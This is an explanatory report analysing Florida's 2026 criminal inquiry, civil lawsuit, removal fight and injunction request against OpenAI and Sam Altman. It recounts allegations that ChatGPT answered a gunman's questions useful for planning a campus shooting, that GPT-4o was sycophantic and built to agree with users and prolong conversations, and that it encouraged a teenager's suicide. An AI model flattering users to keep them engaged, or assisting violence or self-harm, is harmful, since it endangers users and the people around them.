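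The criminal theory relies on Florida's aiding and abetting law, under which someone who aids, abets or counsels another person in a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The Florida Attorney General's Office said Uthmeier concluded from the accused gunman's chat logs that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

But ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to show that the company or someone who worked there was criminally responsible, which is difficult because an accomplice normally has to intend to help with the crime. Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that the accused gunman asked when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. The answers might have helped him plan, but they do not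 show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the plan, let alone wanted it to succeed.

Uthmeier also argues that OpenAI should have alerted the police about the conversations. This is a serious complaint about the company's safeguards, but failing to report a danger is usually different from aiding a crime, so the complaint fits a negligence claim better than a murder charge.

The subpoena could help prosecutors learn what OpenAI knew and who was responsible. It demands the company's policies and internal training materials on three subjects from March 1, 2024 to April 17, 2026:

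- users' threats to harm other people
- users' threats to harm themselves
- cooperation with law enforcement, including when to report a possible crime

If a policy changed during that period, OpenAI must also give the dates. Prosecutors asked for organizational charts and lists of ChatGPT employees as of three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. They also asked for OpenAI's public statements about the attack. These records could show that managers foresaw the danger and decided against alerting the police. Proving that they intended to help a killer would take much more evidence. Uthmeier's announcement lists no demand for documents about how OpenAI designed or trained its models.

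Uthmeier's office widened the investigation later in April to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the main suspect had used ChatGPT. The inquiry was still open in September, and Uthmeier was asking how much executives had known about the chatbot's behavior and what they had intended. He conceded that the state cannot imprison a company.

That month he also proposed a law that would allow criminal penalties for a company whose AI product took part in a crime. The law would cover companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. A court could fine the company, make it pay victims, appoint a monitor or suspend its business in Florida. Uthmeier said the proposal was "not a ban on AI".

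The proposal suggests that Uthmeier sees gaps in existing law, although prosecutors often ask for stronger powers while using the ones they have. The new law would also be specific to AI, so it would lack the current cases' advantage of relying on general law. It would directly conflict with the White House's recommendation on users' crimes.

### Donalds and the AI industry's money

Donalds had a harder choice than DeSantis because he was running for governor with Trump's endorsement. On June 1, the day Uthmeier sued OpenAI, Donalds said he disagreed with the president about preemption. He wanted states to regulate AI because Congress had been slow to deal with problems the public cared about. Three rivals for the Republican nomination, Paul Renner, Jay Collins and James Fishback, had also promised a hard line on AI.

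Donalds publicly endorsed state regulation even though a pro-AI political action committee, Leading the Future, planned to spend at least $5 million on his behalf. In April, Caputo had reported a $5 million donation to Donalds from a leading pro-AI group, which was probably the same commitment.

Donalds did not depend on it either. By the election, he had raised over $150 million more than his Democratic opponent, David Jolly, according to *Florida stays red* (Payne, 2026). The industry also had reasons to prefer Donalds. Jolly proposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers, while Donalds supported building more if local communities made the decision and developers covered the utility costs.

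Donalds won on November 3. He led Jolly 50.1% to 48.7% when the Associated Press called the race (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). Trump had carried the state by 13.1 points two years earlier. Donalds had removed pictures of Trump from his campaign website before appearing with him again in late October.

Uthmeier also won, defeating the Democrat José Javier Rodríguez, who had campaigned on a promise to investigate Uthmeier's part in a scandal over Hope Florida, a state welfare program. A grand jury had placed Uthmeier at the center of that scandal, according to *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal* (Payne, 2026).

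Supporters of state regulation will still hold both offices, but the results are weak evidence that voters chose them for that reason. Jolly's data-center policy was stricter than Donalds's, and the cost of living and Trump's unpopularity also shaped the governor's race.

Donalds takes office on January 5, 2027. He has promised to defend the states' role in regulating AI, but his statements on chatbots are less specific than his policy on data centers. Uthmeier has made more concrete promises, to pursue the criminal-penalties law and to ask Florida's Board of Medicine to investigate chatbots that give medical advice. Legislators cannot take up his law before the regular session in March unless someone calls a special session.

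### Conviction, voter opinion or ambition

DeSantis's record offers some evidence that he believes what he says about AI. He took up the subject before Trump's order made it a test of state power, and he brought the bill back after the House had killed it. Reviving it was a political risk because his influence had fallen sharply since he lost to Trump in the 2024 presidential primaries.

But DeSantis also had something to gain politically. NBC News' *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis leans into AI skepticism* cites eight sources, most of whom had worked for him in government or on campaigns, who attributed his position to both personal belief and the 2028 presidential race. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the likely front-runners, both favor the AI industry, so opposing it sets DeSantis apart from them. A longtime adviser said that he had to "stay relevant".

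Public opinion made this position fairly safe. In a University of North Florida poll released in March, 86% of likely midterm voters supported specific regulations on AI, although they split 48% to 48% on whether they supported AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told Atterbury and Leonard that candidates' own polling showed the same concerns. The Hill put Trump's approval in Florida at 46%, below DeSantis's rating in most polls, so disagreeing with the president on a popular issue was less risky than it had once been.

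The polls do not fully explain the break, however. House Republicans answered to the same voters and still let the bill die twice. Polls also do not show how much people care about a subject when they vote. And politicians may have created some of the concern. One Republican lobbyist told The Hill that DeSantis had "kind of scared people" about AI and data centers.

Ambition best explains when Donalds spoke. He disagreed with Trump in the middle of a primary, while three opponents were promising to be tough on AI, and he could do so without opposing data centers. Ambition may also explain some of Uthmeier's conduct. DeSantis had appointed him, so the November election was his first chance to win the office by vote, and suing a famous company brought him national attention. But Uthmeier had also fought the National Football League and Planned Parenthood, so the OpenAI case fits a broader habit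 of confronting large organizations.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI* reported that Republican legislators in Tennessee, Nebraska and other states also considered AI rules despite Trump's order. DeSantis's presidential hopes cannot explain why they did. Voters' concern about AI probably allowed Republicans in many states to defy the White House, while personal ambition helps explain why Florida's leaders did it so loudly. The session in March will be a better test of conviction, because Donalds and Uthmeier will have to decide whether to use political capital on AI in a year when they face no election.

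## How Florida sued OpenAI without an AI law

After the AI Bill of Rights failed, Uthmeier's lawyers turned mainly to FDUTPA, a 1973 statute. Four of the complaint's ten counts, or separate legal claims, rely on it. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product defect, fraud and public nuisance.

All ten counts rest on the same facts, but Florida must prove different things for each. To win penalties for deceptive advertising, it has to show that OpenAI was likely to mislead reasonable customers. To win damages for a shooting, it has to show that ChatGPT helped cause the shooting, which is much harder.

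### The allegations and OpenAI's answer

The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's policy on parental controls, to which Florida responds "Not so," according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither. It cites OpenAI's claim in a post that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and advertisements that show people using the chatbot to run a farm or a family business but do not mention its mistakes. It also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking by having it remember personal details, imitate emotion and agree with users. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that one model, GPT-4o, had given answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

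Florida alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out in 2024 to beat Google by a day, after one week of safety evaluation instead of the months needed. The state links the model to several deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman at Florida State University and caused addiction among teenagers and cognitive decline.

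Most of these allegations come from news articles, academic studies and other people's lawsuits, and few are based on OpenAI's internal records. Much of Florida's account of the gunman's chats, for instance, comes from a complaint by a victim's widow. Many of the other victims lived elsewhere, including Texas, Maine and British Columbia, and the state does not name any child in Florida whom ChatGPT harmed.

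OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits that make similar accusations over the Florida State shooting. It argues that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If those arguments succeed, they would badly weaken Florida's negligence and product claims, but they do not address the charge that OpenAI misled parents.

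On that charge, OpenAI can point to the parental controls it introduced in September 2025. Florida objects that the controls work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's, and even then parents receive alerts only in "limited situations".

### Four claims under the consumer-protection statute

The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) bans unfair, unconscionable and deceptive business practices (Florida Senate, *2025 Florida Statutes*, 2025). It covers services as well as goods, so Florida can win its FDUTPA claims without settling whether ChatGPT is a product.

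The deception claim is the most straightforward. Under a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Florida does not have to show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. A judge might treat some of the statements Florida quotes as sales talk, such as Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". An assurance that a product keeps teenagers safe is more specific and easier to prove false. Florida also argues that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language falsely represent it as human. That theory is more plausible for young children than for adults, who usually know they are using software.

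Florida cites two tests for its unfairness claim. Under the first, a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers. Under the second, from a 2014 appeals court decision, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit. Florida lists ten practices, including offering ChatGPT to children without checking their ages and releasing it without adequate safety tests. OpenAI would probably dispute that the harm outweighs the benefit, since Florida itself says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state.

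The unconscionability claim looks weakest. Florida quotes a rule that requires both a lack of meaningful choice and contract terms that unreasonably favor one side. It argues that users must accept OpenAI's terms or go without ChatGPT, but it never identifies an unreasonable term. Instead it repeats that OpenAI misled people and left out safety features, which the other claims already cover.

The fourth claim uses the standard of conduct in COPPA, the federal law on children's data. FDUTPA allows this because a violation can be based on any law against unfair or deceptive practices, according to the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025). Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the provision covers such laws as they stood on July 1, 2017, so the cutoff matters only if Florida relies on an amendment made after that date.

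COPPA applies to a service aimed at children, or to an operator with actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. Florida relies on actual knowledge, which it infers partly from widespread reports that children use ChatGPT and from how easily they can enter a false birth date. OpenAI could reply that knowing some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is one. Conversations in which children gave their ages would be better evidence, and Florida alleges that some children did give them.

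Florida could have sued under COPPA, because the act lets state attorneys general enforce it in federal court. In paragraph 234 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office declines to use that power and treats the alleged violations only as unfair practices under Florida law. This choice and the general disclaimer of federal claims in paragraph 30 help Florida keep the case in state court. OpenAI can still argue that COPPA's preemption clause blocks the claim based on those violations.

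Even the purely state-law claims depend partly on federal standards. FDUTPA requires judges to give "great weight" to how the FTC and federal courts had interpreted the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices as of July 1, 2017. That cutoff probably reduces the weight a Florida judge must give the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy.

### Negligence, product, fraud and nuisance claims

Florida's other six claims come mainly from judge-made law, though the nuisance claim also cites two state statutes.

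| Claim | What Florida must prove | Its main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendants failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm | They designed and tested ChatGPT poorly |
| Gross negligence | They consciously disregarded a serious danger | They released GPT-4o despite warnings from OpenAI's own scientists |
| Strict liability for design | ChatGPT is a product with a dangerously defective design that caused harm | It volunteers suggestions about self-harm and violence |
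| Strict liability for failure to warn | ChatGPT is a product, and the lack of a needed warning caused harm | OpenAI did not warn of addiction, cognitive decline or dangerous suggestions |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation, against the OpenAI companies only | They made a false statement to win customers, who relied on it and suffered harm | They told the public that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| Public nuisance | The defendants harmed the health, safety or order of the community | They endangered children and others across the state |

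Under strict liability, Florida does not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but it must show what was wrong with ChatGPT's design. It argues that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary users expect and that its risks outweigh its benefits. It counts human extinction among those risks because Altman has discussed the possibility, but that argument would do little to help a jury decide whether ChatGPT harmed Floridians.

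Florida also argues that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. It suggests a chatbot without the harmful features, which is plausible for settings such as the memory that OpenAI turned on by default. Its other suggestions, that OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, concern how the company was run and are not really designs.

The fraud claim has gaps too. Fraud ordinarily requires a knowing or reckless falsehood, but Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, and "should have known" describes carelessness. Florida also names no parent or teenager who relied on OpenAI's assurances.

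Public nuisance traditionally covers problems such as blocked roads and polluted water. States have also used it against opioid makers, with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it considered the theory too broad for a lawful product. The theory appeals to Florida because a judge who finds a nuisance can order the defendants to end it. Florida also wants money for its costs.

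### What Florida wants the court to order

Uthmeier told reporters that OpenAI should pay and change "the program to ensure there are parental controls", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. The most detailed request in the complaint concerns children under 13. Florida wants a permanent order that stops OpenAI from collecting their data unless it:

- tells parents what it collects, how it uses the information and when it discloses it
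- gets verifiable parental consent
- lets parents review the information and refuse further use
- stops requiring children to disclose more than ChatGPT reasonably needs
- keeps the information confidential and secure

These are essentially COPPA's own requirements, which a Florida judge would enforce through a state court order.

Florida also wants the court to prohibit OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and from continuing any practice that violates FDUTPA. The last request could affect much of ChatGPT's design. If OpenAI may not offer ChatGPT without "adequate age verification", someone has to decide what is adequate, and the same is true of safety testing and features that encourage compulsive use.

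FDUTPA gives a judge ample power to make such decisions. A court can place "reasonable restrictions upon the future activities" of a defendant, and even order a company to reorganize or dissolve (Florida Senate, *2023 Florida Statutes*, 2023). An injunction applies throughout Florida unless the judge provides otherwise. In September the state asked for a much broader restraint (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

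The lawsuit could lead to new rules on chatbot design, warnings and parental consent, similar to those in the failed AI Bill of Rights. But the bill would have required parental consent for every minor's account, whereas the lawsuit specifically requests it only for data from children under 13.

The bill would also have been easier to enforce, because Florida would have had to prove only that a company lacked a parent's consent, without persuading a judge that this was unfair. But FDUTPA has no equivalent of the bill's 45-day period for correcting violations.

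### How large the penalties could be

Under FDUTPA, a defendant can owe up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Carelessness can count as willful here, because the statute covers a defendant that should have realized it was treating consumers unfairly or deceptively as well as one that knew.

Suppose a judge found that OpenAI had unlawfully collected data from 20,000 Florida children under 13, and counted one violation per child. The maximum penalty would be 20,000 × $10,000, or $200 million. The 20,000 is illustrative, although it fits Florida's allegation that "tens of thousands" of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT.

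No court has decided how to count violations in this case, and the penalty section in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) has no rule for it. The maximum penalty would be $100,000 if a judge counted each of the ten unfair practices Florida alleges once, and $20 billion if each child had held 100 conversations and the judge counted every conversation.

A judge can also impose less than the maximum, or waive the penalty if OpenAI has already fully compensated consumers. If OpenAI proves that a violation was an honest error despite reasonable precautions, Florida can recover only what the company gained from it. Florida generally has four years to sue over a violation, which covers ChatGPT's whole history since its launch in November 2022.

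Florida puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so a $200 million penalty would be about 0.02% of that. An order to verify users' ages or redesign the chatbot could affect the company more than the penalty. Any penalty would go into the state's general fund, not to the families.

Florida is also seeking damages, including treble damages (three times the actual loss). FDUTPA's section on the attorney general's remedies provides only for consumers' actual damages, so the state would need another legal basis to triple them.

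### Proving that ChatGPT caused the harm

Causation is the biggest obstacle to the negligence and product claims. In the Florida State case, OpenAI can argue that the gunman's decision to attack broke the link between its conduct and the deaths. A careless company may still be liable if it could have foreseen such a crime. OpenAI warned in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. This helps Florida show that the danger was foreseeable, but the state must also show that the answers the gunman received made a difference. That will be hard if he could easily have found the same facts elsewhere and would have attacked anyway.

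The suicide cases may involve a closer connection between the chatbot and the harm, because the chatbot was talking to the person who died. Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Raine and helped him plan his death. But his parents have their own lawsuit in California, and Florida would have to connect such conduct to injuries in Florida.

To support its claims about addiction and cognitive decline, Florida relies on academic research that may not prove them. It cites, for example, an MIT Media Lab study in which people who spent more time on ChatGPT were lonelier. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may use it more. Studies like this can help show a risk that OpenAI should have disclosed, but they are much weaker evidence that ChatGPT injured particular Floridians.

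### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict liability applies to products, and Florida simply asserts that ChatGPT is one. Elsewhere in the complaint, it calls ChatGPT an "online service", because COPPA covers websites and online services. The two descriptions can both be true, since a company can distribute an app to millions of people and also run a service through it. But OpenAI can quote the complaint when it argues that ChatGPT is a service.

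OpenAI's better argument is that the alleged danger comes from words. Courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product, even when a reader follows them and gets hurt. But a chatbot also has features a book lacks, such as account settings and memory, and OpenAI decides how they work.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case over a Florida teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against another chatbot company proceed if they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. A state judge does not have to follow that ruling, but if one did, Florida could more easily challenge ChatGPT's missing age checks than its answers about guns.

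### Altman's personal liability

A chief executive is not automatically liable for everything his company does, so Florida has to show that Altman personally took part in the wrongdoing. FDUTPA helps the state somewhat, because its penalties can apply to "any agent or employee" of a company as well as to the company itself.

The most concrete allegation is that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Proving this would directly support a claim that he ignored a known risk, but Florida would still have to connect the missing tests to harm in the state.

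Much of the rest of the case against Altman is less useful. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes at length his earlier businesses and his dismissal by OpenAI's board in 2023, when colleagues accused him of lying. Even if those accusations are true, misleading a board is different from misleading Florida consumers. Courts also generally do not let a party use someone's bad character to prove misconduct. Florida left Altman out of the fraud claim, which concerns OpenAI's statements about teenagers.

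Altman can also contest the Florida court's jurisdiction over him. Florida's answer is that he directed and approved conduct affecting people in the state. Evidence of decisions he made about Florida or users there would strengthen that argument.

### The exclusion for injury claims

FDUTPA does not apply to "a claim for personal injury or death", according to the Florida Senate's *2026 Florida Statutes* (2026). Federal judges in Florida have cited this exclusion when people sued manufacturers over injuries. Florida nevertheless includes the shootings and suicides among the facts supporting all four of its FDUTPA claims.

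The state can answer that it is punishing deception rather than seeking compensation for deaths. That argument is persuasive for civil penalties and an order against false advertising, because neither depends on anyone's injury. It is less persuasive if Florida seeks FDUTPA damages over a suicide. The state would probably have to pursue those damages through negligence or product liability, where proving causation is a problem.

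The damages still available under FDUTPA may be small. *Cases Citing Statute 501.211*, a compilation of rulings on consumers' claims, includes a 2006 appeals court decision that measured damages by how much the deception reduced the value of what the customer had bought. If the same rule applies when the attorney general sues for consumers, paying subscribers might recover part of their fees, but people who used the free version would have little to claim.

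A separate exclusion covers conduct that federal or state law requires or specifically permits. Trump's order does not qualify OpenAI for this exclusion, because it expresses a general preference for light regulation and does not specifically permit any of the practices Florida is suing over.

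## The dispute over whether a federal or a state court hears the case

On July 2, 2026, a month after Florida sued, OpenAI removed the case from Highlands County to the federal court in Fort Pierce. It argued that the count based on COPPA, the federal law on children's data, raised a question of federal law. Judge Aileen Cannon rejected that argument and sent the case back to state court in September.

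### Why the choice of court matters

Florida demanded a jury trial, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A state jury would come from Highlands County alone, while the federal court in Fort Pierce draws jurors from Highlands and four other counties. The judges differ more than the juries, because Florida's trial judges face election every six years and federal judges serve for life. OpenAI might therefore expect a federal judge to feel less pressure in a popular case against a technology company.

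Federal and state courts also treat Florida law differently. A federal judge hearing a claim under Florida law must follow the Florida Supreme Court and, where that court has not ruled, predict what it would decide. Federal judges are often reluctant to predict that a state will expand liability. Florida's courts can decide what Florida law is, and this suit raises several open questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product. Law360 reported that OpenAI has already put that question to a federal court in the Florida State shooting suits. The two court systems could therefore give different answers about the same software.

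Federal court would also have made it easier to move the case out of Florida, because federal judges can transfer a suit to another district or combine it with similar ones. When Florida sued Meta in a federal court in Florida under Uthmeier's predecessor, Ashley Moody, the case joined hundreds of others before a judge in California. Moody asked for the trial to be held in Florida. According to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*, the judge refused because suits under COPPA generally have to be filed where the defendant is located, and said Florida would have to refile. That experience gave Uthmeier's lawyers a good reason to use COPPA only as a standard of conduct when they sued a company based in San Francisco.

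In a second case, Uthmeier himself sued Snap in state court under a Florida law that restricts children's social media accounts. Snap moved the case to federal court by citing its contracts to run advertisements for the federal government, Courthouse News reported. In August 2025 Judge Mark Walker refused to send it back and also denied Florida a temporary injunction because he found the law probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). A state judge might have reached the same result, since the same Constitution would have applied. In a related case brought by technology trade groups, however, a federal appeals panel lifted an order by Walker that had blocked the law.

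Removal also takes time. A defendant can remove a case by filing a notice, without a judge's permission, and the state court must stop work until a federal judge sends the case back. Mealey's reported that Florida told Cannon OpenAI was simply trying to delay the litigation. Whatever OpenAI intended, about ten weeks passed between the removal and the reports of the remand.

### Why OpenAI needed a federal question

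Federal courts can hear only the kinds of cases that the Constitution and Congress allow. Companies most often reach federal court through diversity jurisdiction, which covers disputes between citizens of different states when enough money is at stake. The families and victims who sue OpenAI are citizens of some state, so their cases can qualify. Florida's case cannot qualify, even though all six defendants were from outside Florida, because the Supreme Court has held since the nineteenth century that a state is not a citizen of any state.

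A 2005 federal law created another way for large class actions and similar mass lawsuits to reach federal court. In 2014, the Supreme Court mostly ruled out that option for suits by attorneys general, holding that a suit with a state as the only plaintiff is not a mass action, even if the state seeks money for many residents.

OpenAI therefore had to show that the case arose under federal law. Under the well-pleaded complaint rule, judges normally decide this by looking only at the plaintiff's own claims. A federal defense is not enough, even if everyone expects it to decide the case. OpenAI could not stay in federal court by arguing that federal law overrides Florida's claims, or by citing Trump's December 2025 order.

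Nine of Florida's ten counts gave OpenAI little basis for arguing that the case belonged in federal court. The exception was Count IV, the FDUTPA claim based on COPPA, a federal law. That count was potentially enough to put the whole case in federal court, because a federal court with jurisdiction over one claim can usually also hear state claims that arise from the same facts.

### What each side told the judge

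On July 10, eight days after the removal, Florida asked Cannon to send the case back to state court. Breckenridge quotes the state's argument that the complaint "expressly disclaims any cause of action under federal law". The state added that the COPPA violations were only one of several theories supporting its consumer claims. Others, such as those about safety testing and ChatGPT's reliability, had nothing to do with COPPA.

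OpenAI replied that Count IV arose under federal law anyway. It also argued that applying COPPA to what it called "artificial intelligence research services" was a novel question, Tom's Hardware reported. The two sides finished filing their arguments on July 31.

Florida wanted OpenAI to pay the costs and attorney's fees that resulted from the removal. Under a 2005 Supreme Court decision, a judge should usually award fees only if the defendant had no objectively reasonable basis for removal. OpenAI used the same standard to oppose a demand for fees after it removed a Georgia radio host's defamation suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asks 11th Circ. To Uphold Fee Ruling*. Florida called the removal of its own suit "preposterous", which seems too strong. The state cannot win Count IV without proving that OpenAI violated a federal law, so OpenAI had a serious argument, even if precedent was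 mostly against it.

### When a state claim raises a federal issue

A state-law claim occasionally arises under federal law because it depends on a federal question. Three Supreme Court decisions define this narrow category.

In Merrell Dow v. Thompson (1986), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. They based one of their negligence claims on the manufacturer's alleged violation of federal labeling law. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this claim did not belong in federal court. Congress had not let private people sue under the labeling law, and the majority inferred from this that Congress did not want federal courts to hear state claims based on violations of that law.

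In Grable v. Darue (2005), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result and allowed the case into federal court. The Northern District of Indiana's *State of Indiana v. TikTok, Inc* summarizes the facts. The Internal Revenue Service had seized a company's property to satisfy a tax debt. The company later sued the new owner under state law, claiming that the agency had not given notice in the way a federal statute required. The central dispute was over what that statute meant, and the federal government had a direct interest in being able to sell seized property. The Court also expected few such cases, so allowing them into federal court would not disturb the division of work between federal and state courts.

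In Gunn v. Minton (2013), an inventor who had lost a patent case sued his lawyers for malpractice because they had raised an argument too late. His claim depended on whether that argument would have saved his patent, a question of federal patent law. The Supreme Court still held that the case belonged in state court, because the answer mattered to the inventor and his lawyers but not to the federal system as a whole.

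From these cases courts have drawn a four-part test, which Duane Morris' *New York State Court of Mind* (2025) sets out. A federal court has jurisdiction over a state claim only if the federal issue is:

- necessarily raised
- actually disputed
- substantial
- suitable for a federal court without disrupting the balance between federal and state courts that Congress approved

A defendant must satisfy all four parts of the test. In the case Duane Morris describes, a magistrate judge concluded that New York's suit over a data breach at the insurer Allstate failed it.

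The federal appeals court for Florida, the Eleventh Circuit, is similarly strict. The Middle District of Florida's *Aaron J. West, M.D., P.A. v. Drago* (2025) quotes its rule that a state claim must "really and substantially" involve a dispute over the validity, construction or effect of federal law, so the mere presence of a federal issue is not enough.

### How the test applies to the COPPA count

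OpenAI's argument was strongest on the first two parts. Count IV fails unless OpenAI violated COPPA, and OpenAI denies that the law applies as Florida says. Florida replies that COPPA is one theory among several, but this works only if a court treats all the consumer-protection counts as a single claim that the state could win without proving a COPPA violation. Florida had made this harder to argue by putting its COPPA theory in a separate count.

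This makes Florida's case a closer call than some that states had won. When Arkansas sued TikTok for misleading consumers about the Chinese government's access to their data, the company argued that the suit raised federal concerns about national security and foreign affairs. Judge Susan Hickey sent the case back to state court because TikTok had not identified any element of the state's claims that depended on a substantial question of federal law, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Judge Grants Ark. AG's Motion to Remand TikTok Deceptive Trade Case* (2023). OpenAI could identify such an element in Florida's claims.

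OpenAI had more trouble showing that the federal question was substantial. In Merrell Dow, the drug company had also argued that its federal issue was new, since nobody had settled whether the labeling law covered sales abroad. The Supreme Court answered that jurisdiction does not depend on novelty. Much of Count IV also depends on facts, such as whether OpenAI knew that particular users were under 13. A finding on those facts would resolve Florida's claim without clarifying much about what COPPA means for other companies.

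OpenAI could distinguish Merrell Dow on the ground that Congress let state attorneys general sue under COPPA and sent those suits to federal court. Congress also required them, in most cases, to notify the FTC beforehand so that the agency could join. A state that enforces the same rules through its own consumer statute can sue without notifying the FTC, which arguably upsets the arrangement Congress chose.

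But Congress allowed attorneys general to bring COPPA suits and did not require them to do so instead of suing under state law. The last part of the test also favors Florida. State consumer statutes commonly borrow federal standards, and FDUTPA does so expressly. If borrowing a standard were enough to create federal jurisdiction, companies could move a large share of ordinary state consumer enforcement into federal court.

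### Complete preemption and COPPA

OpenAI could try to avoid these obstacles by arguing complete preemption, because the complaint's disclaimer would not matter if Florida had no state-law claim left to bring.

To succeed, OpenAI would have had to show that COPPA provides the only remedy for such conduct, as the National Bank Act does for usury by national banks. But the FTC and the states enforce COPPA, and parents have no right to sue under it. Its preemption clause bars state liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal rules, which suggests Congress expected some consistent state liability to survive. A judge could hardly read COPPA as replacing every state claim about children's data.

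Whether Florida is demanding something inconsistent with COPPA is a matter for an ordinary preemption defense, which a state judge can decide.

### What Cannon decided

Cannon, whom Trump appointed in 2020, had dismissed the criminal case against him over classified documents. In the OpenAI case, she ruled for Florida on both issues. Mealey's reported that she found no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law and held that complete preemption did not apply. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) also reported that she sent the case back to state court.

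The first holding means that Count IV did not meet the four-part test, because a claim that met it could have stayed in federal court. COPPA could still matter to the case, since a Highlands County judge may now have to decide whether and how it applies to ChatGPT, the question OpenAI wanted a federal judge to answer. State judges regularly interpret federal law, and their interpretation of COPPA would not bind the FTC or any federal court.

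Cannon's ruling also leaves open whether OpenAI broke any law and whether Florida's courts have jurisdiction over Altman. The state judge can consider every ordinary preemption defense afresh. If Florida's appeals courts uphold a ruling against OpenAI on a federal defense, the company can ask the US Supreme Court to review that issue.

Attorneys general in other states can cite the ruling to show that a general consumer statute may incorporate a federal standard without turning the suit into a federal case, but the ruling does not bind other judges. New Mexico also kept a state-law suit against Meta out of federal court and later won large awards in state court.

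### Why OpenAI has little chance of an appeal

Section 1447(d) of the federal judicial code makes most remand orders "not reviewable on appeal or otherwise". The Supreme Court applies this to remands for lack of jurisdiction even when the judge made a mistake. The rule keeps defendants from spending years on appeals over which court hears a case, but it also means nobody can correct any error in Cannon's reading of the Grable test in this case.

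There are exceptions for some civil-rights cases and for defendants who remove a case because they acted under a federal officer. The Eleventh Circuit heard two federal-officer appeals in the summer of 2026. In July, Wilson (2026) wrote the court's opinion in an Alabama town's suit against 3M over chemicals in a river. In August, the Eleventh Circuit (2026) reconsidered another remand after the Supreme Court clarified the test for federal-officer removal. OpenAI based its removal on a federal question, so these exceptions are unlikely to help it.

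Snap had used federal-officer removal to move Florida's suit to federal court, and Florida was still fighting the move in March 2026. *Fla. Asks 11th Circ. To Send Snap Suit Back To State Court* (Bolado, 2026) reported that the state accused Snap of trying to claim federal-officer status on the basis of advertisements for federal agencies. The dispute shows the risk of keeping a case in federal court when jurisdiction is doubtful. An appeals court that finds no jurisdiction can undo everything the trial judge decided, however late the objection comes. The Eleventh Circuit therefore tells trial judges to resolve doubts in favor of remand.

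OpenAI could try again to move the case to federal court if Florida amended its complaint to add a federal claim, but the state has strong reasons not to. Florida's next step in Highlands County was a September motion for a temporary injunction against both OpenAI and Altman, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

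## Florida's request to stop OpenAI developing new models

On September 28, 2026, less than three weeks after the case returned to state court, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. A trial could be years away, so the order could last a long time. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants the order to cover Altman too. Florida's specific requests in June had concerned ChatGPT, but the state now also wanted control over models that OpenAI had not yet built.

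### What Florida wants before trial

Rohrer (2026), in *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*, and Stan (2026), in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, describe the requests. Until the case ends, OpenAI would have to stop:

- developing AI models without independent safety guardrails
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
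- falsely advertising ChatGPT as "safe, accurate, or reliable"
- giving ChatGPT a human manner, including first-person language
- having ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

The requests about data and advertising closely follow the June complaint. The ban on minors goes further, because the complaint's detailed demands about children covered only those under 13. It is also stricter than the failed AI Bill of Rights, which would have let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent.

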